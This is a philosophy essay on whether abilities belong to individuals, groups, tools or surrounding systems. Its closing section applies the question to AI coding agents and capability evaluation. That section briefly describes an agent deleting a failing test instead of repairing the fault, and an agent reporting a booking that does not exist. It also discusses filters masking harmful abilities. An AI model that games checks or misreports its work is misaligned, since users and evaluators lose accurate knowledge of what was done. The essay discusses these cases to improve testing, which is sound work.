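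The pattern must *robustly secure* the outcome, which rules out flukes. Fifty philosophers at a conference are not able to all hit the bull's-eye tonight, because although each can throw a dart towards it, in most nearby situations somebody misses. Robustness comes in degrees, so the East Germans may have been more able to bring down the Berlin Wall in 1989 than in 1969. Robustness also depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. Early in 1989, the East Germans were probably able to bring down the Wall, but not to bring it down on 9 November.

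Collins considers it an advantage that her definition contains no "if", because masks and finks cause trouble for conditional analyses. But a pattern of behaviour secures an outcome only in the sense that the outcome would follow if the members did their parts. Her definition therefore seems closer to Jaster's success rate than its wording suggests, although it uses the group's behaviour where Jaster uses one person's intention.

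Now let X be Ana's arrival at work. Ana is able to wait at the stop, ask for the ramp and steer herself on board. The driver is able to stop, lower the ramp and drive the route. If both do these things, she nearly always arrives, so the pair has the ability to get her to work. When the ramp jams, the driver cannot lower it, so the pair lacks the ability that morning.

If the driver refuses to lower a working ramp, however, he is still able to lower it, so the pair has the ability but doesn't use it. Collins makes the same point by imagining everyone on Earth touching their nose at four o'clock next Tuesday. It won't happen, but it would if aliens threatened to destroy the planet otherwise. She thinks it is politically important that groups can't claim to be unable when they are only unwilling. Her definition distinguishes a refusal from a missing ramp, as Ana surely would, while Jaster's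 success rate does not.

The refusal also shows that the pair's ability is different from Ana's own, because that morning the pair can get her to work and she can't get there by herself. But the case of the journalists makes it hard to say who else has the pair's ability. If Ana and the driver have it together, so does the group made up of Ana, the driver and a passenger asleep at the back. We could exclude the sleeper by saying that only the smallest group able to do something has the ability to do it, though Collins doesn't add this restriction.

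### Volcanoes, pills and ramps

Collins argues that abilities can belong either to agents or to things that agents make up, such as a mob. Volcanoes and pills are neither, so she rejects the possible objection that a mob is "able" to storm a building only in the loose sense in which Krakatoa is able to erupt or a pill is able to cure a headache. The distinction matters because we want to know whether intentional behaviour lies behind an outcome. For the same reason, she holds that not everything people do together exercises an ability. She and her mother have the ability to make eye contact, since either of them can close her eyes, but hearing each other is not an ability because they can't help it when they are close together.

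A group that includes a ramp fails the requirement that each member be able to do its part, because a ramp has no abilities. Ana and the driver can have an ability together, but Ana, the driver and the ramp can't. Latour's association of planes, airports and ticket counters can't have one either, for the same reason. The ramp still affects whether the two people have their ability, since without it nothing they did would get Ana onto the bus.

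A defender of networks could object that this follows only from how Collins defines her terms. What people do with machines also results from intentional behaviour, so her reason for separating mobs from volcanoes doesn't exclude a mixture of people and things. We could easily change the definition so that only the members who are agents need abilities. But making the ramp a member would tell us nothing new about when Ana can get to work, because we had already taken account of it when we asked whether the pattern would get her there.

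Vetter's own notion is broader. She holds that collections of objects can have powers jointly, which she calls joint potentialities (Pickup 2016, *Vetter on Varieties of Potentiality*). For example, uranium and boron rods like those in Whittle's case together have a potentiality to chain-react, though perhaps only to a low degree. So Ana, the driver and the ramp may well have a joint power, even if it isn't an ability. But Vetter's only condition for having a joint power is that the objects exist, so such powers are probably everywhere. The fact that a network has one is no reason to deny that Ana has abilities of her own.

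### Able but not obliged

If humanity is able to halt climate change, it may seem to follow that humanity ought to. Almost all philosophers who ascribe abilities to large non-agentive groups also ascribe obligations to them. Collins does not, and gives this argument:

1. Non-agentive groups cannot make decisions.
2. Only something that can make decisions can have an obligation.
3. Therefore, non-agentive groups cannot have obligations.

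For the first premise, suppose that every person decides to help halt climate change. Saying that humanity decided then adds nothing to saying that each person decided, and each person still has the final say over her own decision. This is also true if some people persuade others on an internet forum.

Conditional promises are a harder case. The philosopher David Velleman thinks that if I say "I'll go for a walk if you will" and you answer "Then I will", we settle together what both of us will do. Collins compares this to a motorist who resolves to turn left if the car in front does. Both drivers' decisions cause the second car to turn, but the drivers haven't decided anything as a group. Collins admits it matters that the walkers have spoken to each other and the motorists haven't, but she still thinks an exchange of remarks can cause two people to act without itself being a decision. Her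 argument is less convincing for two friends, who would naturally say "we decided to go for a walk", than for humanity as a whole.

Collins supports the second premise by observing that we make demands of adults, companies and states, but not of infants or volcanoes. Someone excused from an obligation usually still owes something in its place, such as an apology, whereas a creature that can't make decisions owes nothing, which suggests that it never had the obligation. Obligations are also supposed to guide decisions, but if God or aliens ordered us through a giant loudspeaker to halt climate change, no single listener could simply decide to do it. Collins concludes that humanity is able to end some of the world's ills but has no obligation to, though each agent has obligations because of those ills.

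Other philosophers disagree. Wringe (2025), in *What Can We Do?*, argues that people can appropriately feel collective regret about harm they could have prevented by forming a collective agent, and that this suggests groups can have obligations without being agents. Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, say that several people can have an obligation together only if each can see the situation from the group's perspective and think about what they ought to do together. Knudsen (2025), in *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, describes people in an adventure race who see a child fall into a lake. None is strong enough to save the child alone, but after exchanging glances they do it together. Knudsen thinks such a group may be answerable for what it does.

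Collins limits her argument to very large groups and allows that joint obligations may be more plausible for two people, so the racers are not a clear counterexample. But even two people can have a joint ability without a joint duty. Ana and the driver may together be able to get her to work, but only the driver has a duty to lower the ramp.

### Joint ability as a relation

Albertzart thinks it is a mistake to attribute abilities to pluralities of agents, because abilities belong to agents who can choose whether to use them, and a plurality is not an agent. A natural reply is that "Hannah and Jane" refers to two agents, not one peculiar thing, and the ability belongs to both. Albertzart accepts that we can talk this way but asks who controls whether they use the ability. Answering that they control it jointly is uninformative or circular, since people can choose jointly only if they already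 have a joint ability to do so.

Another complaint is that Collins and others define joint ability in terms of outcomes, when abilities are normally abilities to *act*. People in a stuffy room raise the carbon dioxide level by breathing out, and a theory of joint ability should explain how this differs from dancing together. Collins could perhaps exclude breathing as she excludes hearing, but she can't exclude the forest path example, because the walkers chose to walk.

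Albertzart proposes instead that a joint ability is a relation between agents, as marriage is a relation between spouses. Suppose Hanno and Jane are ballet dancers. Hanno is able to dance a pas de deux with a partner of suitable height, weight and skill. He has this ability because of what he is like, and would have it even if no such partner existed. Jane has a matching ability. Because of these two abilities, Hanno and Jane stand in the relation of being able to dance a pas de deux together. Each thereby gains a further ability, to dance it *with the other*. Hanno's further ability is *extrinsic*, meaning he has it partly because of something outside him. He loses it if Jane breaks her leg or no longer wants to dance.

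This deals with the problem of control without requiring several agents to choose anything together. Hanno can't control whether Jane dances, but if she is willing, he can choose whether to dance with her.

On this account, a joint ability must be an ability to perform a joint action. Theories of joint action differ, but most require that the participants share a goal or plan, and that they know about and respond to one another's intentions to contribute. Knudsen similarly requires that members exercising what he calls joint capacities do their parts because they belong to the group and adjust to one another as they go. For example, several gun owners who happen to fire at once are not attacking as a group.

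The two accounts differ on a case that Albertzart adapts from Collins's philosophers. A very large crowd of hopeless darts players each throw at a board, and the outcome in question is that *at least one* of them hits the bull's-eye. With 1,000 players, each with one chance in 200, the probability of this is 1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. That looks robust, so by Collins's definition the crowd is able to hit the bull's-eye. Albertzart denies this because the hit results from the number of throws and not from a joint action, and compares the crowd to a woman who plays the lottery for ever and is almost certain to win eventually, but isn't able to pick the right numbers.

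Whether the crowd has the ability seems to depend on what the players are doing. If they each throw a dart independently at a different fair, it is odd to say that they were able to hit the bull's-eye together. If instead a publican bets them that they can't hit it, and they queue up to throw until somebody does, they can win the bet and they know it, even though each throw is a matter of luck. Similarly, Kenny could be certain of getting a red card if he were allowed to draw 27 of the 52 cards. Requiring a joint action explains the difference between the two darts cases, which Collins's definition does not. It also suggests that Albertzart is wrong to treat reliance on statistics as the problem.

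One difficulty for the relational account is that people often say "we" can stop climate change, though the billions of people involved can't perform a joint action. Albertzart replies that such remarks may be about what is possible in a wider sense, or about an ability to create an ability. Somebody who can't recite a long poem by Schiller may still be able to learn it, and some people may similarly be able to organise the rest into a group agent that could then act. This reasonably explains a campaigner's "we can", but it doesn't fit the path in the forest, which needed no organising. Collins's account seems more useful for tracing such outcomes to what people did, and the relational account for saying who has an ability.

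### What each person keeps

The duet shows that the modest argument is right about some abilities, because the ability to play it is neither Hannah's alone nor Jane's alone. But it doesn't show that needing help makes an ability shared. Albertzart imagines Adam and Bertrand carrying a heavy table across a room together. Adam could carry it alone after a good night's sleep, and Bertrand could after a big breakfast. Miller, in *Joint Abilities, Joint Know-how and Collective Knowledge*, holds that joint abilities belong to individual agents who possess them jointly, and reserves the term for things that none of those agents could do alone. On this view, the two men would lose their joint ability whenever they had slept and eaten well. Albertzart finds this implausible, and it does seem better to say that they can carry the table together whether or not they have slept and eaten well, which would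 mean that people can share an ability without needing each other.

Which abilities the driver shares with Ana then depends on what they do together. A surgeon's ability to operate on a particular patient involves the patient, but Albertzart denies that it is a joint ability, because the patient doesn't have it as an agent. Ana is more active than the patient. She and the driver adjust to each other at the kerb with the shared goal of getting her on board, so boarding the bus is plausibly a joint action. The journey across town is less like a joint action, since he usually doesn't know where she is going. So on the relational account they probably have a joint ability to get her onto the bus but not to get her to work, while on Collins's account they have both abilities.

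Neither account takes an ability away from Ana. If she and the driver have a joint ability to get her on board, the relational account also gives her an ability of her own, to board with his help. Joint abilities conflict with the radical argument because Collins defines what a group can do in terms of what its members can do, and Albertzart derives the relation between two dancers from what each can do. On either view, if no individual had any abilities, groups wouldn't have any either.

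A defender of the radical argument could instead say that joint abilities come before individual ones. Pickup notes that joint powers often seem to rest on individual ones, but that Vetter doesn't say in general how the two are related, because some joint powers may be emergent, meaning that they don't simply follow from the powers of the parts. To use this point, the defender would need a case in which a group can do something although none of its members brings an ability of her own. The duet isn't such a case, because Hannah could play the piano before she met Jane.

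## Whether needing something makes it part of the ability

Hannah could play the piano before she met Jane, but not before somebody had built a piano. Both interdependence arguments start from facts like this and conclude that if an action needs something, that thing has a share in the ability. Defenders of individual ability reject this step. They regard the piano as an *enabling condition*, something the action needs but that is not part of the agent or her ability.

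### Too many owners

When the footballer Gareth Bale curls a free kick over a wall of defenders, gravity brings the ball down in time to go into the net. Wheeler uses this example in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* to illustrate a view many philosophers hold about the surroundings in which people use their abilities. On this view, gravity makes the goal possible, but Bale doesn't share his ability with it. Yet the kick needs gravity as much as Ana's trip needs a ramp, and Bale needs oxygen to take it. If everything necessary for using an ability had a share in it, gravity and oxygen would share in almost every human ability.

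If everything Ana's trip needs had a share in the ability, the list of things with a share would also never end. The trip needs whatever the ramp needs in order to work, so if the ramp has a share, so do its hydraulic fluid, the refinery that made the fluid, and whatever the refinery needed. The trip also needs the route not to be flooded, and it is hard to see how the absence of a flood could have a share in anything.

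Necessity is also too strict a test. Ana needs a driver, but any driver on the rota will do, so this morning's driver was not necessary. If only necessary conditions had a share in the ability, gravity would have one but the man who drove her to work would not. The interdependence arguments therefore need a narrower principle that includes at least some helpers and excludes gravity.

### A key and its door

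A power can depend on something without belonging to it. If a locksmith changes the lock on a front door, the old key loses its power to open that door, although the key itself hasn't changed. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick uses this example to argue that some powers are extrinsic, like Hanno's ability to dance with Jane. She defended the idea in her doctoral thesis, *The metaphysics of dispositions* (1999), and in a 2003 article.

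Another of her examples is vulnerability. If two towns are exact duplicates but one has a friendly army camped outside, only the undefended one is vulnerable to attack. Vulnerability looks like a disposition, since a vulnerable town would be harmed if an enemy came, and it is vulnerable even if no enemy ever comes. But if exact duplicates can differ in vulnerability, it doesn't depend only on what a town is like inside.

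Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis all held that every disposition is intrinsic, and Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, defends that view against McKitrick. A natural reply to the example of the key is that its real power is to open locks of a certain shape, which it keeps when the locksmith changes the lock. McKitrick can agree that the key has this power and add that it also had the power to open that particular door, which is the one someone locked out of her house cares about. Park also appeals to the intuition that an object would have its dispositions even in a world that contained nothing else. This is plausible for a glass's fragility but much less so for a key's power to open a particular front door, so the intuition may come from thinking mainly about things like glasses.

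If McKitrick is right, Ana's ability to get to work can be extrinsic and still be entirely hers. Similarly, the power to open a door belongs to the key, even though it depends partly on the lock.

A critic may answer that the lock also has a power, which is to open when somebody turns that key in it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis describes this kind of pairing, which the philosopher C. B. Martin had often emphasised. Two things are each disposed to respond to the other, and they produce the response jointly. But each has its own disposition, and the key and the lock can open the door together without a further power that belongs to both. The same may be true of Ana and the driver.

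### Otto's notebook

In McKitrick's argument, the surroundings are not part of the thing that has the power. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) make the bolder claim that some of what a person uses is literally part of her mind.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimated that turning a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen by pressing a button takes about 300, including the time needed to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to find out *whether* a shape will fit, and not only to move it into place. The button then does a job that the player could have done in her head. According to Clark and Chalmers, when part of the world does something that we would readily count as thinking if it happened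 in the head, it is part of the person's thinking. Philosophers call this the *parity principle*.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

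They do not think that every notebook is part of its owner's mind. Otto's qualifies because of four features:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he reads there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers have doubts about the fourth, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They also consider the objection that Otto can't read his notebook in the shower or in the dark. They answer that Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep, yet nobody says she loses her beliefs then.

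These conditions are the kind of narrower principle that the interdependence arguments need. They exclude oxygen, which Otto depends on even more than his notebook, because he doesn't look up information in it. The conditions are about beliefs, so they don't apply directly to a ramp, but we could adapt them by asking whether a thing is reliably available to someone and whether they use it without having to think about it. Ana's wheelchair would easily pass. The ramp would do worse, because she has to ask for it and it sometimes jams.

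In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa object that arguments like this confuse being causally connected to something (*coupling*) with having it as a part (*constitution*). They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms up, and the strip and the room constantly affect each other, but the bending doesn't spread into the room. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they add that the nerves leading to a muscle make it contract without being part of the muscle. They also joke that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician.

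The philosopher Alva Noë asks why, if somebody needs pencil and paper for a calculation, we shouldn't regard them as part of the calculating. Adams and Aizawa think that remarks like this rest on an unjustified step from needing a thing to having it as a part. Calling the person and her tools a single system doesn't make the tools part of the calculating either. An air-conditioning system includes a compressor, but the air is conditioned as it passes over the cold coil, and compressing the refrigerant is a different process. Similarly, Ana, the driver and the bus may form a transport system without each of them having the ability to get to work.

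The objection defeats any argument from coupling alone, including the argument that the ramp shares in Ana's ability simply because she can't board without it. It is weaker against Otto's case. Clark and Chalmers do point out that a person performs worse without the external part, which is also true of oxygen, but their main argument is that the notebook does the same job as memory. Adams and Aizawa accept that being outside the head doesn't by itself disqualify something, but they deny that the job is the same. In their view, thinking involves representations whose meaning doesn't depend on anything else's meaning, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook means something only by convention. They admit that psychology has no settled account of what makes a process cognitive, so this part of the dispute remains open.

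Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their conclusion gives little support to either interdependence argument. They say that Otto himself extends beyond his skin and includes the notebook, not that he shares his belief with it. Nobody thinks a pianist shares her ability with her fingers, since they are part of her. If a notebook or a wheelchair can be part of a person in a similar way, an ability that depends on it may belong to that person alone.

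### Credit for getting it right

Clark and Chalmers allow that other people could play the notebook's role. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's memory might hold some of the other's beliefs, and a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals. This is harder to accept than the notebook case because a waiter, unlike a notebook, has his own mind.

Philosophers of knowledge face the same difficulty when they ask who deserves credit for a true belief. On one popular view, you know something only if you got it right through your own cognitive ability. Pritchard (2010), in *Cognitive ability and the extended cognition thesis*, combines this view with the idea that devices can extend the mind. He thinks the person must also have integrated a reliable device into the way she forms beliefs, so that her success is to a significant degree creditable to her.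 Otto does well by this standard because he decides what to write in his notebook and takes care to keep it with him. Someone who found the notebook on a bench and believed the first address in it would do badly.

"To a significant degree" is weaker than "mostly", which matters in an example from the philosopher Krist Vaesen that Wheeler discusses. Sissi checks luggage at an airport. The work is so dull that inspectors stop paying attention, so the airport installs new scanners that sometimes show a fake weapon to keep them alert. Sissi then spots a real gun that she would probably have missed with the old scanner. Vaesen thinks that she knows the gun is there but that the credit belongs to the new scanner or to whoever decided to install it. But if she needs only a significant share of the credit, she seems to have it, because she recognised the gun, even though the scanner kept her alert.

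It also matters what the credit is for. Kenneth Aizawa imagines a student called Otis who skips his chemistry classes, smuggles cards with the answers into the exam, and gets an A. When his tutor finds out, Otis argues that the cards are part of his mind, but she fails him because the exam was meant to test other capacities. Wheeler replies that if Otis had relied on the cards for long enough, he might have grounds for an appeal. But whether or not the cards are part of his mind, Otis deserves credit for finding the answers and not for working them out. Similarly, Marta, the engineer who speaks through an interpreter in Osaka, deserves credit for the warning about the bridge but not for putting it into Japanese.

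*How Far Can Extended Knowledge Be Extended?* identifies two conditions in Pritchard's idea of credit. The belief must come from the person's cognitive ability, and she must take responsibility for it. The chapter also argues that difficulties arise when another person with knowledge, rather than an artefact, extends her cognition. This is what one would expect, because an interpreter, unlike a notebook, can take responsibility for the information they provide.

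Calvisius Sabinus, the rich Roman in Wheeler's title, had such a bad memory that he sometimes forgot the name of Ulysses. He bought slaves, had them memorise Greek poetry, and kept them at the end of his couch during dinner to supply him with verses, which he often failed to repeat. The philosopher Seneca, who tells the story in a letter, says Sabinus believed he knew whatever anybody in his household knew. When a guest urged him to take up wrestling, Sabinus, who was thin and sickly, protested that he could hardly stay alive. The guest told him to think of all his strong slaves. The joke works because owning a wrestler obviously doesn't make you able to wrestle. Treating the slaves as part of Sabinus's memory would also give him credit for what they had learned.

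### What "can" leaves to context

Some of these disagreements might disappear if we paid more attention to the word "can". On the theory that the linguist Angelika Kratzer has developed since 1977, which Santorio takes as his starting point, words like "can" and "must" each have a single core meaning, and the context supplies the facts to hold fixed. "Hydrangeas can grow in this region" may be true even if none do, because the soil, water and light would allow it. Applied to people, the theory is roughly this:

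"S can do A" is true in a context if and only if S does A in at least one possible situation that fits the facts held fixed in that context.

David Lewis wrote in 1976 that he could speak Finnish, unlike an ape, because he had the right sort of larynx and nervous system. He added that he couldn't speak Finnish, because he had never learned any, so nobody should take him to Helsinki as an interpreter. The two claims are consistent because the second holds more facts fixed than the first.

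Likewise, Ana's manager can be right that she can get to work by bus, and someone at the depot can be right that she can't, because only the person at the depot takes the jammed ramp as given. "Nobody can get to work alone" is also true if we don't take the existence of roads, drivers or air as given. Much of the argument between Reynolds and common sense may arise because the two sides are correctly answering different questions.

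But people who agree about every such sentence can still disagree about whose ability it is. On the standard version of Kratzer's theory, "can" applies to a whole sentence. "Ana can get to work" means that Ana's getting to work fits certain facts, which doesn't assign an ability to her or anyone else. "This region can grow hydrangeas" has a different subject from the earlier sentence about hydrangeas but reports much the same facts.

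The word "able" may be different. Santorio points out that "Most students are allowed to enroll in this class" can mean either that most students each have permission or that the class is allowed to take most of the students. "Most students are able to enroll in this class" has only the first kind of meaning. This suggests that "able", unlike "allowed", applies only to each student separately. "Able" is also more demanding than "can". We might say that a complete beginner at darts can hit the target on this throw, because beginners are sometimes lucky, but not that she is able to.

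English seems to treat abilities as belonging to individuals, which is some evidence that they do. But Koshak and Reynolds think common sense about ability is mistaken, and they would expect the language to reflect that mistake. Contextualism explains how "can" works and shows that some disagreements are only apparent, but it doesn't settle whether a helper is a condition of an ability or has a share in it.

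### Four tests

Both sides rely on four tests to tell whether something a person needs is part of the ability or only a condition for it. The table shows how they apply to Ana's driver, the violinist's violin and Marta's interpreter.

| Test | Ana's driver | The violin | Marta's interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: without this helper, does she lose the specific ability? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
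| Substitution: would she lose it if another of the same kind took its place? | No | No | No |
| Portability: does the helper go where she goes? | No | Usually | Only if Marta brings her |
| Control: does the helper decide anything about what happens? | Whether to lower the ramp, and how to drive | No | Which words the audience hears |

The removal and substitution tests give opposite answers in all three cases. Under the removal test, everything is part of the ability, including gravity, which leads back to the endless list of owners. It tests what a specific ability depends on, which neither side disputes. The substitution test seems to exclude every helper, but its results depend on which replacements we consider. Another interpreter could replace the first, but a passer-by who knew no Japanese couldn't. An orchestra can replace the violinist with another one, but that doesn't show that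 the ability to play isn't hers. The test is more useful for finding out where the skill is. Almost anyone could press the button that lowers the ramp, but few people could do the interpreter's job. Otto's notebook is unusual because another notebook, even an excellent one, would be useless to him.

The portability test fits Vetter's view that abilities are stable features people can rely on in many different situations, unlike the opportunities the world offers them. Clark and Chalmers discuss a similar idea, the "Naked Mind", a set of resources that a person can bring to any task wherever she is. They reply that reliable availability is what matters, and that a calculator can be as reliably available as a brain. That seems right about calculators, but gravity is more reliably available than either. To exclude gravity, we have to ask what a person *takes* with her, not just what she always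 finds when she arrives. Ana takes her wheelchair and her skill at steering it, but not the driver.

Portability and control give different answers about the violin and the driver. The violin travels with the violinist but has no control over what is played, while the driver stays in his city and makes many of the decisions. The two tests conflict less than this suggests, because "part of the ability" can mean two things. A helper might be part of the person who has the ability, as Otto's notebook may be part of Otto, or it might be somebody else who also has the ability. Portability is evidence about whether a helper is part of the person, and control is evidence about whether the helper has the ability too. The violin could therefore at most be part of the violinist, and the driver could at most be a second person who has the ability.

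The control test also needs a restriction. A second owner must help determine how the action goes, and being able to prevent it isn't enough. A caretaker who can lock the concert hall decides whether the violinist plays there tonight, but he has no share in her ability to play. When the driver lowers the ramp, he is rather like the caretaker opening the hall, although he does more once he starts to drive. The interpreter has a better claim than either, because she shapes every sentence the audience hears. If she translated "the bridge will fall" as "the bridge needs attention", the meeting would get a much weaker warning than Marta gave, and Marta would have no way of knowing.

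## Whether an AI model or the system around it has the ability

An interpreter chooses the words for somebody else's message. The parts of a coding agent, an AI system that changes computer programs on request, are harder to tell apart than an interpreter and a speaker. OpenAI's Codex uses a model, a scaffold (which programmers often call a "harness") and tools that are much older than language models. When Codex repairs a program, it isn't obvious whether the ability to do so belongs to the model, the whole system or the person who asked.

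### From a request to a finished change

Suppose Priya maintains a website that should log you out on all your other devices when you change your password, but doesn't. She opens Codex and types "fix the bug in the auth module", an example request from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*. The auth module is the part of a program that handles logging in.

The model can't take in her sentence directly. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin describe the core of a language model as a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that could come next. A separate program, the tokenizer, turns text into tokens, and an inference procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Repeating this produces text. So the model needs other software even to answer "hello", much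 as Ana needs air to hum.

The scaffold supplies most of the other things the job needs. It first puts the user's request into a set of written instructions for the model, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains. In Priya's case, the model's first output is a command to open a file. The scaffold checks that Codex has permission, opens the file, adds its contents to the text and sends everything back to the model. Next the model outputs a command to run the tests that Priya's colleagues wrote for the module. An ordinary testing program runs them, and one fails. The model outputs replacements for four lines, the scaffold saves them in the file, and the tests pass. A linter, a tool that checks code for common faults, then finds an unused variable, which leads to another edit and another round of tests. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to Priya instead of a command.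 OpenAI points out that the main product is often the code on the user's machine rather than this message.

ByteByteGo is roughly right that the model does the reasoning at each step and the scaffold handles everything else, but the scaffold also determines what information the model reasons about. A model can take in only so much text at once, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) reports that the scaffold in Codex has strategies for managing this limit. If the scaffold shortened the record of Priya's job and left out the name of the failing test, the model might repair the wrong thing.

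Priya can affect the result too. If she explains how to reproduce a bug, or gives Codex a browser to try the site in, Codex may repair a bug it would otherwise have missed. Testers make a similar effort, called elicitation, when they want to see the best a model can do. It can involve better prompts, more tools or further training.

In a 2026 engineering article, Anthropic writes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. The article also distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome, since a flight-booking agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. Whether the model could do Priya's job alone depends on whether the job is to write the fix or to fix the website. If she pasted the file into a chat window, the model could write the four correct lines without the Codex scaffold, but it couldn't save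 them in the file.

### A conditional analysis for models

Harding and Sharadin wanted an account of capability that would be useful to people who test models. In 2024 they proposed a conditional analysis that doesn't assume a model can literally try to do anything. Slightly simplified, it is:

A model has the ability to do A if and only if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at A on the tasks where its output is best explained as aimed at doing A.

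The clause about explanation takes the place of trying. To apply it, Harding and Sharadin suggest changing the input and seeing how the output responds. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for "23 + 34". If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. Now suppose the prompt tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question is. Its answer is still correct, but it would also answer 57 to "24 + 34", so the better explanation is that it is repeating a number. An output can also be directed at adding and still be wrong, just as a person can try and fail.

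This matters for coding agents because they can make a test pass in more than one way. Codex could repair the fault in Priya's module or delete the failing test. A tester can find out which of these the output is directed at by moving the fault to a different function. If the edits follow the fault, that suggests the system is repairing it. If the failing test disappears wherever the fault is, the system is only getting rid of failures. Harding and Sharadin would exclude runs that delete the test rather than count them as failed repairs. A system that deletes the test in 95 runs out of 100 and repairs the fault in the other five would then succeed every time it "tries". They recognise this problem and advise caution about any ability that a model tries to use on only a narrow range of tasks.

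Real models have also succeeded for the wrong reasons. Harding and Sharadin mention BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT's performance dropped.

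Requiring reliability excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of outputting exactly the four lines Priya needs, but it plainly can't program. The reliability required depends on the ability, and for something like producing hate speech, a single success may be enough to worry about. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also sets a minimum probability of success to exclude lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar tasks, with nothing that corresponds to trying. On that definition, a model that had memorised all the answers to a group of tasks would seem to have the capability. Harding and Sharadin would say that such a model has an ability only in settings where no new task ever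 comes up.

The background conditions include the prompt, the tokenizer, the inference procedure and the rest of the scaffold. A model has to succeed under only one set of these conditions to have the ability, so a failure under another set doesn't show that it lacks it. Harding and Sharadin compare this to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in a badly lit room. Linguists and psychologists call the underlying capacity *competence* and its use on a given occasion *performance*. *Representation in large language models* (2025) repeats their complaint that people who test models often confuse the two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A model that can't answer in the test's required format may still assign a higher probability to the correct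 continuation than to the wrong one.

### What this means for testing

On this account, a fair comparison between two models may require different prompts and scaffolds, because each model should work under the conditions that suit it best, much as violinists in a competition play their own violins. A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way, is then evidence of an ability but can't define one.

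The account also separates a model from its safeguards. Suppose a perfect filter blocks every harmful output before users see it. Harding and Sharadin say the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, though the model and filter together lack it. The filter masks the ability, as packing masks the fragility of a vase. They think training a model on human preferences usually has a similar effect, because it makes the model less likely to try to do harmful things but no worse at doing them.

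But if the training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try, most people would say it had lost the ability, even though the conditional might still be true. The example of Larry and the red sweets raises the same problem. Harding and Sharadin could borrow the requirement that some suitable action be practically available, and they suggest measuring availability by how likely the model is to perform the action. It is less clear how low that probability has to be before the ability is gone.

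Proving that a model lacks an ability is also hard, because nobody can try every set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a little further training may help, because a model that quickly learns to do something probably had most of the ability already. But the forum post *When does capability elicitation bound risk* explains that training a model to imitate human demonstrations may not show how good it can be at a task it does best by some inhuman strategy.

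Later work offers an alternative to looking for the best conditions. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a test score is evidence of capability only given some theory of what capability is, and that testers rarely state theirs. They adapt a standard model from human testing:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed score on question i, and θᵢ is the underlying capability the tester wants to measure. The next three terms are the effects of the question's wording, of settings such as how randomly the model picks tokens, and of context such as standing instructions. The last term, εᵢ, is random error. Jo and Wilson point out that wording, settings and context push a model's scores up or down systematically. Theories of human testing, in contrast, treat most mistakes as random.

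In their worked examples, they assume that the effects of wording average out to zero over the natural ways of asking a question. Capability is then an average over those wordings, whereas Harding and Sharadin look for the best case. Suppose a model repairs bugs like Priya's 90 per cent of the time with one carefully written prompt, but only 40 per cent of the time on average with programmers' own wordings. For Harding and Sharadin, it has the ability if 90 per cent is reliable enough, while on the averaging view its capability is 40 per cent. A company choosing a tool for its staff should probably care about the average, while someone who fears that criminals will misuse the model should care about the best prompt the criminals could find.

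### When the scaffold does the thinking

If we treat the scaffold as part of the circumstances, the model has the ability according to the conditional analysis, just as Ana has the ability to get to work when we hold the ramp fixed. Harding and Sharadin treat the scaffold this way, but they call the choice largely conventional. They count as part of a model whatever stays fixed across all tests of it. Testers often change the scaffold and keep the trained network, so by this rule the network is the model. They add that an especially complex scaffold, such as one that chains many calls to a language model, may be best seen as creating a new model.

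This rule makes the boundary depend on what testers happen to do. The Codex scaffold isn't tied to one model, as InfoQ notes, so an engineer could keep the scaffold and swap models. By the same reasoning, she could treat the scaffold as having the ability and the model as a background condition.

Scaffolds that do much of a task themselves raise a more serious problem. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model builds a scaffold for a weaker one, which can then perform much closer to the level of stronger models. The paper describes this as reallocating reasoning, because the strong model works out the structure of the task once and the weaker model handles what is left. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires success under only one set of background conditions, so it seems to imply that the weaker model already had the ability before it had the scaffold. That is like saying that Ben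 can hit the target because Camille will guide his dart.

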